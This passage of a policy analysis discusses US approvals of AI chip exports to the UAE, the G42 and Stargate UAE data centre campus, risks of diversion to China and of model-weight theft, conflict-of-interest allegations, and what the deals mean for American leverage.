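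Building plans have changed less than one might expect. Amazon told customers to move to other regions and gave no date for finishing repairs, and the UAE began considering underground data centres, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). OpenAI, which was to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus and eventually take 20% of it, had still not signed a lease in September. According to the Journal, the deal appeared stalled. It is unclear how much the war contributed to the delay.

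Construction nevertheless continues. Nvidia said in October that its plans in the region "have not changed", though its interest in selling chips there gave it good reason to sound calm (Combs, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, 2026). The UAE had received a first batch of new American chips by July (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, 2026). In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to operate before the end of the year (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026).

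### Are the deals good for US leverage?

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the approvals as part of a "Compute Diplomacy" in which the United States uses chips to build partnerships. On this view, a Gulf state that builds its AI industry on Nvidia processors and American cloud services will have little room for Huawei and will need American permission for each new generation of chips, while American companies will run most of the computing power. G42's record supports the argument, since it dropped its Chinese suppliers and may soon no longer be an Emirati company.

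Critics worry most about China. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports the fear that the UAE could rent its new computing power to Beijing. This gap was serious in July, but BIS has since narrowed it with the November limit on renting to Chinese customers. The limit applies to G42 too, because BIS's end-use controls still bind approved companies. A front company could still hide the real customer, as it could in Malaysia. Smuggling seems less likely from a large campus that American companies help to run than from a small reseller, because someone would notice if several thousand processors went missing.

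An attacker could copy a model's weights from a data centre without removing any chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute said that being a great partner on Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, responded to such criticism by saying that the July rule would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't easily check his claim because the detailed security requirements aren't public.

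Washington's motives for the deal are also disputed. MGX used a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it looked like an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the payment influenced the rule, and BIS's military and commercial reasons could be enough to explain it. But the suspicion makes it harder for American officials to tell Singapore that trustworthiness alone decides who gets chips.

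The supporters are probably right that the deals increase American influence for the next few years. The UAE has chosen American technology, wants much more of it and has accepted conditions that few other governments would. BIS also retains strong leverage, because it can remove a company from the approved list or let G42's approval lapse in April.

The risk grows with the size of the campus. Washington could cut off G42 and lose little if the campus had 35,000 chips. If it had more than a million, and American developers relied on many of them, Washington would have to consider the harm to its own companies before threatening the UAE, and Iran would have a much more valuable target within range. A sensible policy would therefore keep the most important training runs and the only copies of valuable models elsewhere, and use Gulf data centres mainly for work that can move quickly to another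 region.
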